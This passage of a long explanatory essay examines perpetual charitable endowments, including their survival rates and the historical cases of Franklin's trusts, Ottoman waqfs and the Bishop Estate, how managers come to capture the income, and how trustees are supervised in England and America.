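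When the trusts ended in 1990, Boston's held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2.3 million. After inflation the two gifts had grown about 76-fold and 35-fold, or by 2.2% and 1.8% a year, compared with the roughly 4,000-fold growth that Franklin had projected. These rates leave out whatever the cities spent on public works after the first century, but that spending could not explain so large a gap. The gifts also grew more slowly than the American economy. The share of the economy that £1,000 represented in 1790 would be worth several hundred million dollars today. Still, the funds lasted two hundred years and made loans to craftsmen.

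*Let Us Give To Future*, a post by Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias that quotes a magazine article on such schemes, describes Franklin's imitators. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797 with about £600,000, ordered most of it to accumulate until every living heir was dead, when more than £19 million was supposed to go to their descendants. The litigation lasted 62 years, employed more than a hundred lawyers and used up much of the fortune. Anna Mott, a suffragette, did better with a more modest plan, leaving $1,000 to grow for a century. The city of Toledo received $215,000 in 2002.

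Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, was the most ambitious. From 1936 he put $2.8 million into trusts that were to run for five hundred or a thousand years for the benefit of the Unitarian Church, the state of Pennsylvania and Hartwick College, whose gift would mature in 2936. His children were to serve as trustees. The American tax authorities argued that the trusts would wreck the tax base of the country, if not the world. The economist Jack Rothwell testified in a Pennsylvania court in 1977 that the trusts "would absolutely own the world". The courts eventually let the trusts stand, but made them pay out their income every year instead of accumulating it. The last dispute ended in 2005.

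Rothwell's prediction depends on the gap between returns and growth. Suppose a fund starts at a hundred-thousandth of the economy's yearly output, pays out nothing and earns 5% while the economy grows at 2%. It reaches the size of the whole economy's output in about 400 years. Long before then, as Hanson points out, so much saving would probably have pushed returns down. He regards this as a benefit, since lower interest rates would make people pay more attention to the distant future. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that returns may fall below growth unless the risk of catastrophe is large. Hanson replies that returns have historically been higher than growth. In practice, the courts stopped the accumulation while the trusts were still tiny compared with the economy.

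Wellington Burt's trust legally kept his Michigan fortune from his family for ninety-one years. It paid out little during that time, and the American economy grew enormously, yet his heirs finally divided about $100 million. Gwern, the pseudonymous writer who runs gwern.net, puts the original fortune at around $400 million after adjusting for inflation, so the trust lost about 1.5% a year in real terms. At the 4% that universities earned, it would have grown to some $14 billion. This comparison is too harsh because a private trust pays taxes that universities do not, but even a 1% return would have produced nearly $1 billion.

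Readers of *Remote Descendants and the Real Beneficiaries of Long-Term Trusts*, a 2011 post on the law blog The Faculty Lounge, disagreed about what went wrong. One was convinced that the trustees had stolen heavily from the beneficiaries. Another thought that much of the money had probably stayed in the family business, and that Michigan lumber had been a bad investment. The argument is hard to settle from outside because the heirs can see that *r* − *c* − *p* came to about −1.5%, but without full accounts they cannot tell whether the cause was a low *r*, an inflated *c* or improper payments.

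### Survival as a yearly risk

These calculations assume that the endowment still exists. If a share *S* of endowments lasts a century and the danger is the same every year, the yearly risk of failure is

*h* = 1 − *S*^(1/100).

About a fifth of one group of Ottoman cash waqfs, which lent out their capital at interest, lasted a century, which gives a risk of 1.6% a year. Gwern cites an estimate that 99% of businesses and organisations disappear within a century, which gives 4.5%. The differences look small but have large effects:

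| Yearly risk | Last a century | Half are gone after | Last a thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 years | 0.7% |
| 1.6% | 20% | 43 years | 1 in 10 million |
| 4.5% | 1% | 15 years | 1 in 10²⁰ |

The risk of total loss lowers a fund's expected growth much as an annual fee would. A fund that earns 5% a year after costs, pays out nothing and faces a 1.6% annual risk of total loss has an expected growth rate of about 3.3%. At a 4.5% risk, the rate falls to 0.3%, which is slower than the economy grows. A founder who wants to help people a century from now would then do about as well by spending the money at once, even before counting the good that early spending does.

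A constant risk is a strong assumption, though. Suppose that half of all endowments face a risk of 0.5% a year and the other half 4.5%, and nobody can tell them apart. Then 31% last a century. If they all faced the same risk, that survival rate would imply that about one in 130,000 lasts a thousand years. The true figure is one in 300, because nearly all the high-risk endowments fail in the first century, leaving mostly low-risk ones. Very long survival therefore depends mainly on how safe the safest endowments are, which is hard to tell from averages.

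### Gwern and Trammell on the failures

Gwern used the 99% figure against Hanson, who had imagined investments growing for 12,000 years. At that rate the chance of surviving so long is 10⁻²⁴⁰, too small for any growth Hanson assumed to offset. Gwern also cited historical evidence: very few of the Islamic world's many tens of thousands of waqfs survive or grew, and no endowed temple or hospital of the Greek and Roman world survives. The economist Philip Trammell, who has studied whether donors should invest their money and give it away much later, challenged this reasoning.

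One of his objections was that many of the failed institutions may never have been meant to last. Gwern had the stronger argument, because Islamic law did not allow temporary waqfs, and donors who paid for annual prayers until the Second Coming clearly had a long period in mind.

Trammell's more important objection was that the failures were not independent. If a conquest or mass confiscation had a 0.5% chance each year of wiping out every waqf in a region, a waqf would have a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If a rich waqf were split into a billion tiny ones, the same confiscation would end them all, and a historian who counted them as separate cases would conclude that the chance of lasting that long was below one in a billion. Gwern answered that real waqfs had separate managers, properties and tasks, and that correlation widens the margin of error without changing the percentage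 that failed.

Trammell is right about seizure. Twenty thousand waqfs under one sultan are evidence about only one government, and the margin of error matters greatly when the question is whether the yearly risk is 0.5% or 4.5%. But endowments also fail for other reasons. The Ottoman cash waqfs seem mostly to have failed one at a time, while the state that protected them still stood, so their 1.6% is a more useful estimate of the ordinary risk. A founder who spreads money over several countries can reduce the danger from any one government, but each fund still needs an honest and competent manager. The 99% figure is less useful because it includes businesses, which often close or merge when their owners see a better use for the money.

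Gwern and Trammell also disagreed about whether size puts an endowment at risk. Gwern holds that large fortunes attract predators and grow corrupt, and gives the wealth of the medieval English church as an example. Trammell answered that the case against perpetuities depends on risk growing with size, and that poor and weak groups have been robbed too. The Holdeen trusts partly support Gwern. Nobody pursued the $2.8 million they held, but the tax authorities went to court over a projection of what it might become. If this is typical, a higher payout protects an endowment by keeping it small, and the steady growth in share that a 2% payout brings may not be safe.

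### The view from old colleges

Old colleges such as Merton, the endowments most people think of, are a misleading sample because they survived. If a thousand endowments each have a 1.6% chance of failing every year, about eight are left after three centuries. Anyone who estimated the risk from the histories of those eight alone would get zero, and might attribute their survival to habits that the other 992 shared.

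The Ipswich Grammar School trust in Massachusetts ran from 1652 to 2012, longer than any other charitable trust in American history. One explanation is that its main donor, William Paine, cared more about contributing to the town than about controlling it after his death. That may be correct, but testing it would require knowing how many donors with similar priorities founded trusts that soon collapsed.

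Old colleges also receive new gifts, which the equation leaves out. Measured in 1967 dollars, Yale's endowment grew from $34 million in 1920 to $409 million in 1985. Hansmann's table shows that Yale also added about $740 million in gifts over those years. It ended the period with much less than donors had given because it spent the rest on running the university. Living graduates replenish a college's corpus, but a waqf whose founder has died usually has nobody to do so.

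Estimates of investment returns contain the same bias, since the longest and best records come from countries whose markets never closed. Investors in Russia lost everything in 1917, and those in Germany and Japan fared badly in the wars that followed. Gwern suggests that after allowing for such losses, a realistic real return for the twentieth century may be nearer 2% than the 7% that people used to quote for shares. That figure is rough and other estimates are higher, but if it were right, a fund with a 4% payout would lose at least 2% of its corpus every year and have at most 13% left after a century.

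## How managers come to take the income

Many founders promised their beneficiaries a fixed sum and left the rest of the income to whoever managed the property. If rents then rise, the manager receives the whole increase without having to steal, falsify the accounts or disobey the founder.

### A fixed stipend and a rising rent

Suppose a founder endows a charity with a farm that brings in £100 a year. He promises £8 a year to each of ten almsmen, the poor men the charity supports, and lets the manager keep the other £20. Rents then rise by 2% a year and prices by 1%.

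| Year | Rent | Ten almsmen together | Manager | Manager's share | What one almsman's £8 buys, at the founder's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £80 | £20 | 20% | £8.00 |
| 25 | £164 | £80 | £84 | 51% | £6.24 |
| 50 | £269 | £80 | £189 | 70% | £4.86 |
| 100 | £724 | £80 | £644 | 89% | £2.96 |

After a century the rent has grown about sevenfold and the manager's income 32-fold, yet every almsman has received exactly what the founder promised. The manager gains so much because his share starts small. In the first year, a 2% rise in the rent adds £2, which raises his income by 10%.

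The manager also carries the risk. If the rent fell by a fifth, he would lose the whole residual before an almsman lost a penny. There is a good case for giving the residual to the person whose effort matters most, because it gives him a strong reason to find reliable tenants and mend the barn roof. But he can gain a pound either by earning one more from the farm or by spending one less on the almsmen, and spending less is usually easier. A manager who receives 12% of the income gains 12 pence from an extra pound of rent and nothing from a pound withheld from the almsmen, unless he steals it.

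Founders had a sensible reason to fix the sums, because a fixed payment makes theft easy to notice. An almsman entitled to £8 knows at once if he receives £7, whereas one entitled to a tenth of the net income would have to see the accounts. But a fixed payment gives the beneficiary no share of any growth. Many founders probably didn't expect growth. Kuran notes that some chose endowments with a steady income because they assumed that the main cost, such as a teacher's salary, would stay roughly constant.

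### The cash waqfs of Bursa

The usual share of 10% to 15% gave managers of family waqfs little reason to skimp on the beneficiaries. Where the manager's pay was whatever was left over, Kuran says, he had an incentive to interpret the waqf's social obligations conservatively. If a founder told the manager to feed poor travellers, for example, the manager had to decide who was poor and how large a meal should be, and being more generous reduced his own pay.

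The founder sometimes intended the manager to take the income. He often served as the first manager himself and could hire his relatives, so the residual income was often the part of his fortune that he meant his family to keep. The outsiders he had included because custom expected it lost out.

Founders of cash waqfs usually fixed the lending rate. In 1676 Mehmed Ali, a resident of Bursa, endowed 50 *grus* (a silver coin) to pay for a yearly banquet for poor Muslims, and told the manager to lend the money at 10% or 11%. Cizakca (2010), in *Ottoman Cash Waqfs Revisited*, studied Bursa's cash waqf registers from 1555 to 1823. Of the 1,563 entries he checked between 1667 and 1805, all but four had returns between 9% and 12%.

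Moneylenders in Istanbul charged much more. French merchants there reported in letters a market rate of 25% in 1672 and 1686, 20% in 1698 and 18% in 1700. Anyone who borrowed 100 *grus* in Bursa at 11% and lent them in Istanbul at 20% made 9 *grus* a year. The manager was in the best position to do this because he decided who received the loans. The waqf would still collect its 11% and hold its banquet, while the manager would keep the profit that the founder's rule prevented the waqf from earning.

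Kuran states as a fact that managers in Bursa borrowed from their waqfs and lent the money on at higher rates. Cizakca presents this as an inference, and the evidence for it is thin. The registers name borrowers only from 1749. Halil Efendi, who managed seven waqfs in one district in 1767, had borrowed 14 *grus* from two of them. His successor, Ahmet Efendi, managed six waqfs in 1785 and had borrowed 79 *grus* from four. At a margin of eight percentage points, Ahmet would have made about 6 *grus* a year, compared with his salary of 50.5. The margin had probably shrunk by then, because French merchants reported a rate of only 10% in Istanbul in 1748, below the rate in Bursa. Cizakca also found that managers as a group borrowed more as the century went on, but they may simply have wanted cheap credit for themselves.

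In Lefkoşa, now Nicosia, in Cyprus, a manager lent a waqf's money to poor people at 20% or 30%, although the founder had allowed only 10%. The court noticed and accused him of fraud. The fixed rate was meant to protect the borrowers, and the extra interest they paid became the manager's profit.

Fixed rates may also have shortened the lives of the waqfs. Cizakca traced 761 waqfs through the registers and found that 148, about a fifth, lasted a century. He considers this a minimum, because clerks often left out the district that he needed to identify a waqf. Kuran, following Cizakca's earlier work, blames the fixed rates for the failures. If a waqf lends at a fixed rate and spends all the interest, its capital stays at the same number of coins, which buy less as prices rise.

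Cizakca's study supports this to some extent. He examined 36 of the survivors and found that 29 had added to their capital. But he didn't compare them with waqfs that failed, and a waqf that lasts longer has more time to receive additions. No one knows what share of waqfs based on land and buildings lasted a century.

In one of the Bursa waqfs, which helped the people of the Orhan Gazi district pay their taxes, the residual went to the corpus instead of the manager. In 1785 the waqf lent 2,729 *grus* to twenty borrowers and earned 257.5. The manager spent 86.5 (about 3% of the corpus) on taxes, candles, recitations and pay for himself and a bookkeeper, then added the remaining 171 (about 6%) to the corpus. He received a wage, so he gained nothing directly by spending less on the district, although the larger corpus gave him more money to lend.

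### Almsmen, canons and professors in England

English judges decided early who should receive the increase when an endowment's rents rose. In the Thetford School case of 1609, a founder had left land worth £35 a year and divided the whole sum among a preacher, a schoolmaster and some poor people. The land later brought in £100 a year, and the judges held that the charity should have all of it. They reasoned that the preacher, the schoolmaster and the poor would have borne the loss if the rent had fallen, so they should have the gain.

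The reasoning applied only if the founder had given away the whole income. If he had left land to a corporation on condition that it pay fixed sums, the courts might treat the surplus as the corporation's own property. Much of the litigation over the next two centuries was therefore about what a founder had meant. Even a favourable rule did not help beneficiaries who had neither the money nor the knowledge to go to court.

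Henry of Blois, a bishop of Winchester, founded the Hospital of St Cross in Winchester in the 1130s to house thirteen poor men and feed a hundred more every day. In 1696 the master and the resident brethren signed a statement of the hospital's customs under which the surplus belonged to the master. In 1808 another bishop of Winchester, Brownlow North, appointed his son Francis as master. Francis North, later Earl of Guilford, held the post for almost half a century and drew a large income from it while the charity supported few people.

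Much of the money came from fines, lump sums that tenants paid to renew a lease at a low rent. Suppose land worth £100 a year is let for 21 years at an old rent of £10. The tenant saves £90 a year, which at 5% interest is worth about £1,150 when he signs, so he will pay up to that much for the lease. If the master treats the fine as his own and the rent as the hospital's, the hospital's accounts show an income of only £10 a year. Later masters and almsmen also lose money, because they must live on the low rent for two decades. English colleges and cathedrals let land in this way too, so a master could regard it as normal practice.

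The attorney general eventually sued, and in 1853 the judge, Sir John Romilly, condemned the 1696 document and ruled that the hospital's income belonged to the charity. The earl resigned two years later.

At about the same time Robert Whiston, headmaster of Rochester Cathedral's grammar school, made a similar complaint about cathedrals in his pamphlet *Cathedral Trusts and Their Fulfilment* (1849). Henry VIII's statutes had provided for a number of poor scholars at the school and a few students at university. The cathedral's income from land had grown enormously since then, and the dean and canons had shared out the increase, but the scholars still received the sums the king had set. The dean and canons dismissed Whiston, but he won his post back three years later.

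Anthony Trollope used these scandals in his novel *The Warden* (1855). His warden receives £800 a year from an almshouse whose twelve residents each get one shilling and fourpence a day. He is a gentle, generous man who has never asked where his income comes from until a reformer questions it. Like him, an honest manager could produce the pattern in the table of rents above just by accepting the income that his predecessor had.

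The reformers were complaining about money, but a manager can also take the benefit as leisure. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that endowments reduce teachers' need to exert themselves. A teacher paid from an endowment receives the same salary whether or not his pupils learn anything, so his interest is to do as little as his superiors allow. If his superiors are the other fellows of his college, they will overlook his neglect in return for his overlooking theirs. An outside superior, such as a bishop, can make him give a certain number of lectures but has no good way to make them worth hearing.

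Adam Smith, who studied at Oxford in the 1740s, wrote that most of its professors had "given up altogether even the pretence of teaching." In Scotland, where he later became a professor, students paid part of a teacher's income directly in fees, and he thought this kept teachers diligent.

Smith's comparison of teachers paid by fees with teachers on guaranteed salaries has a weakness. Students can tell a dull lecture from a lively one more easily than a true one from a false one, so a teacher who lives on fees may teach what students enjoy. Smith's argument is strongest where teachers have a guaranteed salary and their colleagues share their interest in being left alone. An endowed college could avoid idleness if it were able and willing to dismiss idle teachers.

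### When managers cannot keep the surplus

American law forbids a nonprofit organisation to distribute its profits to the people who control it, so a university president or hospital director cannot take the surplus as the Earl of Guilford did. But donors, unlike shareholders, receive no dividends, so any unspent surplus stays under the managers' control. They might use it to raise their own pay, or hold it in reserve to make their jobs safer and their work easier.

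Core, Guay and Verdi (2006), in *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms*, looked for both effects in the tax returns of 8,727 American nonprofits from 1992 to 2001. Over a third of the returns came from health organisations and a quarter from education. The researchers first estimated the endowment each organisation would be expected to hold, given its size, industry and state, how much its revenue varied and whether it could borrow. They called anything above this its excess endowment.

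An organisation with an excess endowment might be saving for a project, its donors might trust it with more money because they supervise it well, or its managers might be building up a reserve for their own benefit. Saving for a project should produce a temporary excess, but 62% of the organisations that entered the top quarter for excess endowment were still there five years later, compared with 39% for excess cash in ordinary companies. Organisations with a lasting excess also did not expand their services or buildings noticeably faster than others over the following two years.

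Organisations in the top quarter for excess endowment spent 1.77 percentage points less of their budgets on their programmes than others did, and correspondingly more on administration and fundraising. They also paid their chief executives about 8% more than other organisations of similar size that raised similar sums. Good supervision should have made them at least as efficient as others, so Core and colleagues concluded that excess endowments go with worse principal-agent problems.

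The median chief executive in the health group earned $215,520, so an 8% premium is about $17,000. A hospital with a $20 million budget that spends 1.77 percentage points less of it on programmes diverts about $354,000. If these organisations are typical, extra pay for the chief executive is a small part of the loss, and administration is a much larger part.

These are correlations, though, and the model explains only about 24% of the differences in how much organisations hold, so the excess includes every reason for holding money, good or bad, that the researchers couldn't measure. A larger fund also needs more people to look after it, which may account for part of the higher administrative share. The researchers answered the objection that rich organisations pay more because they hire better managers by pointing out that the same organisations were less efficient. They had no data on light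 workloads or job security, which Hansmann suggested as reasons for managers to accumulate endowments, so they may have missed part of what managers gain.

The people who invest the money have a more direct interest in the size of the fund. *Paying Managers of Complex Portfolios*, a study of endowments' chief investment officers, finds that their pay is significantly higher at larger endowments, and that the difference is greater for bonuses than for total pay. This may be reasonable, because a larger fund is harder to run and other employers compete for people who can do it. But an officer whose pay rises with the size of the fund loses a little whenever the university spends more of the fund on students.

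*How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock, Kang and Weisbenner, 2014) compares what American research universities withdrew from their endowments over about two decades with what their own spending rules called for. After a bad year the universities paid out less than their rules called for, although they should have paid out at least that much if an endowment exists to protect teaching in bad years. They did not pay out correspondingly more after good years. They also cut staff after losses.

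The cuts were most pronounced when the endowment was near its value at the start of the president's term. A president thinking only of students would have little reason to care about that figure, but he might well care about leaving the fund larger than he found it. A more innocent explanation is that a low balance makes everyone cautious and donors dislike seeing a fund below its original value. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with Tobin's impartial trustees, because no generation's needs depend on when a president was appointed.

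Brody (1997), in *Charitable Endowments and the Democratization of Dynasty*, argues that managers, perhaps more than donors, determine how much charities save. Fundraisers explain in detail what the income from an endowment will pay for, but rarely why the charity should spend only the income. She asks, "Desperately needing 5%, why not spend 10%?" Her starkest examples are AIDS organisations in the 1990s. One wanted a $100 million endowment in case donations dried up in a recession, others refused to build one because major donors wanted their money spent, and a third settled for a reserve of $2 million. All faced the same epidemic, so patients' needs alone do not easily explain their different choices.

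### The Bishop Estate

The Bishop Estate in Hawaii gave its trustees pay, comfort and control. Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, a descendant of King Kamehameha I, died in 1884 and left her lands to five trustees to found schools for Hawaiian children. The Kamehameha Schools opened three years later. By the 1990s the trust was the largest private landowner in the state and had assets worth billions of dollars. The justices of Hawaii's supreme court chose the trustees, several of whom had been prominent in politics.

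Each trustee was earning roughly $800,000 to $1 million a year. State law allowed them to take percentages of the money the estate received, so their pay could grow even if the schools taught no more children. Some also put their own money into ventures in which the estate was investing, which gave them a personal interest in keeping the estate invested.

The beneficiaries could see very little of this. The scandal began with a quarrel about the schools, where one trustee had been interfering in daily management. Students, parents, teachers and former pupils marched in protest in May 1997. In August five well-known residents, among them a federal judge and a former principal of one of the schools, published an essay called "Broken Trust" in the *Honolulu Star-Bulletin*. They accused the trustees of mismanagement and attacked how the justices chose them. The state investigated, and the federal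 tax authorities threatened to withdraw the estate's tax exemption unless the five trustees left. All of them had gone by the end of 1999.

In the early 1990s the trustees had bought a large stake in the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which was worth far more than they had paid when the bank went public in 1999. Judged by the size of the corpus, they seemed to be fairly good trustees. Their pay looked excessive only to people who asked what work they did for it, which the children at the schools had no way to do.

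### Managers who preserved the fund

Some managers have done well for beneficiaries who were even further away. Kuran describes the historian Miriam Hoexter's study of a waqf in Algiers that supported the holy cities of Mecca and Medina. Between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, its managers enlarged the endowment through shrewd purchases, sales and exchanges of property. They could do this because, unlike many managers, they had the authority to exchange assets.

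The endowment in Algiers grew even though nobody in Mecca could have inspected a shop there, so distance alone does not ruin an endowment. This is limited evidence, because a larger endowment does not necessarily pay more to the people it supports. The Bishop Estate also grew. But the Algiers managers at least used their freedom to add to the endowment, whereas a manager who simply wanted money could have sold good property cheaply to a friend.

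Rich families have also kept fortunes together with hired managers. Many employ a family office, a private organisation that handles their investments, taxes and trusts. Shiffer-Sebba's *Keeping the Family Fortune* (2025) credits bureaucratic practices with preserving the wealth of elite families over several generations. This is plausible, because regular reports and written procedures make it harder for one person to divert money unnoticed, and they keep working after a capable manager retires.

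Unlike most charities, however, a family office has living clients who have money for lawyers and accountants and can often replace the staff. Their descendants may be in a weaker position if the founder put the fortune in a trust whose trustees they cannot remove, as Wellington Burt's heirs discovered.

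## Who supervises when the beneficiaries cannot

Judges in England and America long refused to enforce a private trust unless it had beneficiaries whom a court could identify. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that this rule ensured that somebody with a legal claim could monitor the trustee, and was never a theory about whom trusts ought to help. The English judge Sir William Grant gave much the same reason in 1804, when he struck down a gift to the Bishop of Durham for "objects of benevolence and liberality". He said a court could not enforce such a trust unless there was somebody in whose favour it could do so.

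In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Klick and Sitkoff (2008) regard the threat of a beneficiary's lawsuit as the main thing that keeps a private trustee honest. A trust without beneficiaries does not face that threat.

Legislators have nevertheless allowed more and more trusts of this kind. Crawford lists trusts for animals, for frozen human remains and for private, non-charitable purposes, and thinks the law would probably also allow a trust to maintain an artificial intelligence companion forever. She objects that lawmakers have shifted their concern from protecting beneficiaries to carrying out founders' wishes, which leaves trustees with more discretion and fewer people to answer to. She would place stricter duties on these trustees and limit how long the trusts last and how much property they hold.

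The charitable trust is a much older exception. The law treats a child at an endowed school as a conduit through which a benefit reaches the public, so she normally has no standing to sue, and neither do alumni. In 2006 Pennsylvania's supreme court refused to let the alumni association of the Milton Hershey School, a boarding school for poor children, sue the school's trustees. The Capital Research Center quotes the court as explaining that the trust did not provide for a "shadow board" of graduates.

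Whoever supervises in the beneficiary's place has to find out what the manager is doing, and needs the power to stop him and a reason to make the effort. A private beneficiary has that reason because the money is hers.

### Judges and visitors

Judges had the power to supervise waqfs, but Ottoman judges usually stayed in a town for only a year or two, which gave them little time to learn how its endowments worked. They lived largely on fees for court business, so they earned more from approving a transaction than from investigating an old one. They also depended on the government for their next post, which gave them little reason to resist rulers, though some judges did, as in Mamluk Egypt.

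Kuran adds that judges and managers often worked together to get around founders' instructions, either by interpreting ambiguous deeds creatively or through corruption. Once departures from the deed were common, a judge could infer little about a manager's honesty from another one. In India, state waqf boards now do much of the supervision that judges once did.

English colleges and other charitable corporations had a visitor, who was the founder or someone the founder named, often a bishop. He settled disputes under the corporation's statutes, and nobody could appeal his decisions to the courts. Brody quotes a judge who still praised this arrangement in the early 1990s as "swift, cheap and final."

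A charity's visitor could easily neglect his duty to supervise it. In 1835 a commissioner investigating English charities complained that most visitors were a burden, because their charities escaped the control of the Court of Chancery and the visitors did not look into them. A visitor gained nothing by looking, and nobody could hold him responsible if he didn't. The bishop who was supposed to watch over the Hospital of St Cross was the father of its master.

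### England's charity commissioners

The 1835 complaint came out of a national inquiry that began with Henry Brougham, a lawyer and member of Parliament. While leading an investigation into schooling for the poor, he found endowed schools with almost no pupils. In 1818 Parliament appointed commissioners to examine educational charities, and it soon extended their work to charities in general. The original act exempted the universities, several famous schools and any charity with a special visitor, so it left out many institutions that only a visitor supervised.

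Over the next two decades the commissioners went from county to county and reported on nearly 29,000 charities. They could question trustees and publish their findings, but could not dismiss anyone. They referred bad cases to the attorney general, who had to sue in Chancery, where a long case could cost more than a small charity was worth.

Parliament created a permanent Charity Commission in 1853 and in 1860 let it remove trustees and reorganise charities without a lawsuit. Since the 1960s it has kept a public register. It now oversees about 170,000 charities in England and Wales with a staff of a few hundred, very roughly one for every 400 charities.

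That is still too few to examine most of them closely. In 2013 Britain's National Audit Office concluded that the Commission was not regulating charities effectively. The best-known failure was the Cup Trust, which took in £176 million through a tax-avoidance scheme and gave about £55,000 to charitable causes. The Commission had looked into the trust and at first let it continue because it had the legal form of a charity.

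### Attorneys general

American states kept the older English arrangement, in which the attorney general enforces charitable trusts. According to Open Casebook's *Non-Profit Corporations, Charities, and Foundations*, the attorney general is often the only official responsible for charities, and the United States has 1.8 million nonprofit organisations. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, surveyed state charity regulators and reported in 2016 that they had roughly 350 full-time staff nationwide.

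There is about one official for every 5,000 organisations. If each official could examine twenty a year, each organisation would be examined about once every 250 years. Theft pays when *d* > *pL*, where *d* is the amount stolen, *p* is the yearly chance of being caught and *L* is the penalty. Here *p* would be 0.4%, so the penalty would have to be at least 250 times the theft to deter a manager who cared only about money. But many nonprofits are tiny or are not charities. If only a tenth of them need watching, each of those could be examined every 25 years, and the penalty would have to be at least 25 times the theft.

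Nonprofit Quarterly reports that officials depend on whistle-blowers, donors, board members and the press to tell them which charities to look into, and that they hope to settle most problems with a few telephone calls or letters. Officials rarely publish these warnings, so outsiders cannot tell how often the warnings have worked.

Most attorneys general are elected, and supervising charities wins few votes. Klick and Sitkoff, quoting Brody, note that cynics see attorneys general as aspiring governors. They write that an attorney general may ignore charities, or may step in when a case becomes famous and do what is popular instead of what serves the charity's purpose.

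*Allocating State Authority Over Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* defends the present system. It accepts that attorneys general do little supervising, but argues that reformers overlook the advantages of an official who answers to voters, and the limits that courts and small budgets place on that official. It also argues that proposals for closer supervision assume enough undiscovered wrongdoing to justify the extra burden on honest charities. This is a fair challenge, but wrongdoing is hard to measure when regulators have too few staff to detect it. Adelstein and Boris, in *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?*, note that few studies have systematically examined even the regulators' work.

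An attorney general can have a lot of influence in a large case, as those of California and Delaware did when OpenAI changed its structure. The federal tax authorities can also press a charity to reform, as they did at the Bishop Estate. But Congress wrote exceptions into the tax rules. The trust that supports the Milton Hershey School does not have to spend 5% of its assets a year, as private foundations must, and Klick and Sitkoff report that Congress apparently created the exemption partly to benefit the trust.

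### Fellow trustees, donors and named enforcers

Other trustees are the supervisors closest to the manager. They see the accounts and can sue a colleague for wrongdoing, and a court can hold them liable if they ignore it. At the Bishop Estate, two trustees went to court to remove a third, but only after the scandal had become public.

Many boards fill their own vacancies, and people tend to choose colleagues they get on with. Nordberg (2019), in *Who's in charge, in whose interest?*, points out that the trustees of many British charities are also the charity's "members", who correspond to the shareholders of a company. Such a board is therefore reporting to itself when it reports to the members.

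Donors have a stronger reason to care, at least about their own gifts. Under the traditional American rule, a donor could attach conditions to a gift, but only the attorney general could enforce them. By 2008, almost half the states allowed the founder of a charitable trust to sue as well.

A New York case shows why this could help. R. Brinkley Smithers had promised a hospital $10 million for a centre to treat alcoholism. In the 1990s the hospital decided to sell the centre's building, and the attorney general found that it had also moved money out of the centre's endowment. He settled with the hospital, but Smithers's widow thought the settlement gave away too much, and in 2001 an appeals court let her sue on behalf of his estate.

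Donors can also protect themselves through the form of the gift. Fisman and Hubbard (2003), in *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments*, mention a father who gave his daughter's school storm windows instead of money, because he was sure the school could not use them for anything else. But a perpetual endowment will outlast both the windows and any widow who could enforce the donor's terms. A donor's lawsuit also protects his instructions, which may not match what the beneficiaries need.

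A founder can instead name an enforcer in the deed. Under a 1997 Cayman Islands law, a founder can create a trust for almost any lawful purpose, and only its enforcers can sue the trustees. Any human beneficiaries cannot sue unless they are also enforcers. Many American states let pet owners name someone to enforce a trust for their pet, and courts may reduce the trust if it is excessive. In 2008 a New York judge cut the trust that the hotel owner Leona Helmsley had left for her dog from $12 million to $2 million.

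An enforcer knows his duty and can act without waiting for an official to take an interest. But the founder usually picks a friend or a professional, who may know the trustees well or hope for more work from them. After the founder dies, someone else has to choose the enforcer's successor, and if the trustees do, they choose their own supervisor.

### Do stricter rules change what managers do?

American states have similar charities but different rules, which lets researchers compare them. Fisman and Hubbard scored each state on eight powers that its attorney general might have over charities, using a 1974 survey by the attorney general of Ohio. An expert told the researchers that the states' statutes had hardly changed since. States that scored higher also employed more enforcement staff. Fisman and Hubbard combined the scores with the tax returns of about 5,300 nonprofits that had filed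 every year from 1987 to 1996.

A charity with savings can keep its soup kitchen open in a recession, when more people are hungry and gifts fall, but its managers can divert savings more easily than money they need for this month's bills. Where supervision is weak, donors might therefore prefer a charity to spend their gifts at once.

Hubbard reports in *Precautionary savings and the governance of nonprofit organizations* that in states with poor oversight, managers' pay rose and fell more closely with donations, and charities put a smaller share of donations into their endowments. If donors there held back from funding endowments because they feared theft, weak supervision left less for future beneficiaries even where nothing was stolen. The link between pay and donations could be innocent, since a board may reward a director for raising money, but that explanation would have to apply more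 strongly in states with weak oversight.

Desai and Yetman built an index of state rules for *Constraining Managers without Owners* (2015). Where the rules were better designed to detect and punish misconduct, charities spent significantly more on their purposes, foundations paid out more and managers earned less. In an earlier version of the paper, they separated the rules into two groups. Stronger limits on distributing profits to insiders were associated with higher spending and payouts, while stricter reporting requirements were associated with lower pay for insiders. This may be because an embarrassing salary is easier to spot in a published report than a poor use of money.

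These comparisons suggest that supervision does some good, although states that regulate charities strictly may also have more demanding donors or more careful boards. The researchers mostly measured how much money reached the charity's work. A regulator can check this from the accounts, but the accounts do not show whether the charity bought the right things, invested wisely or served as many people as it could.

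When the managers of a company make poor decisions, somebody may buy it and replace them. This happens less often to nonprofits. According to the Cato Institute's *Control Without Ownership*, a summary of research on American hospitals, hospital systems acquired 4.8% of for-profit hospitals each year but only about 2.8% of similar nonprofit ones. Chief executives and directors left much more often after an acquisition, so the threat of one should matter to them. The underlying study finds that nonprofits with poor finances were half as likely as for-profit hospitals to be acquired or closed. Some of these hospitals may deserve protection because their patients have nowhere else to go, but that protection also helps bad managers keep their jobs.

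### The sale of Hershey

Milton Hershey and his wife, Catherine, founded the school for orphan boys in 1909. In 1918 he gave his shares in the Hershey Company, then worth $60 million, to the school's trust. The trust still controlled the company in 2002, with about 32% of the shares but 77% of the votes. This stake made up 57% of the trust's $5.8 billion in assets.

The trustees worried about depending so heavily on one company, and staff of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had encouraged them to diversify. On 25 July 2002 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they planned to sell their controlling stake in Hershey. The company's shares rose that day from $62.50 to $78.30.

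Residents of Hershey protested against the sale with yard signs and rallies, and former executives and trustees campaigned against it. Fisher, who was running for governor that autumn, went to court to stop it. He conceded that the trust was imprudently undiversified, but he argued that a buyer would cut jobs and that the public was the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. The trustees replied that the public benefited when a charity carried out its own purpose, which in this case was to educate poor children. On 4 September a judge ordered a halt to the sale.
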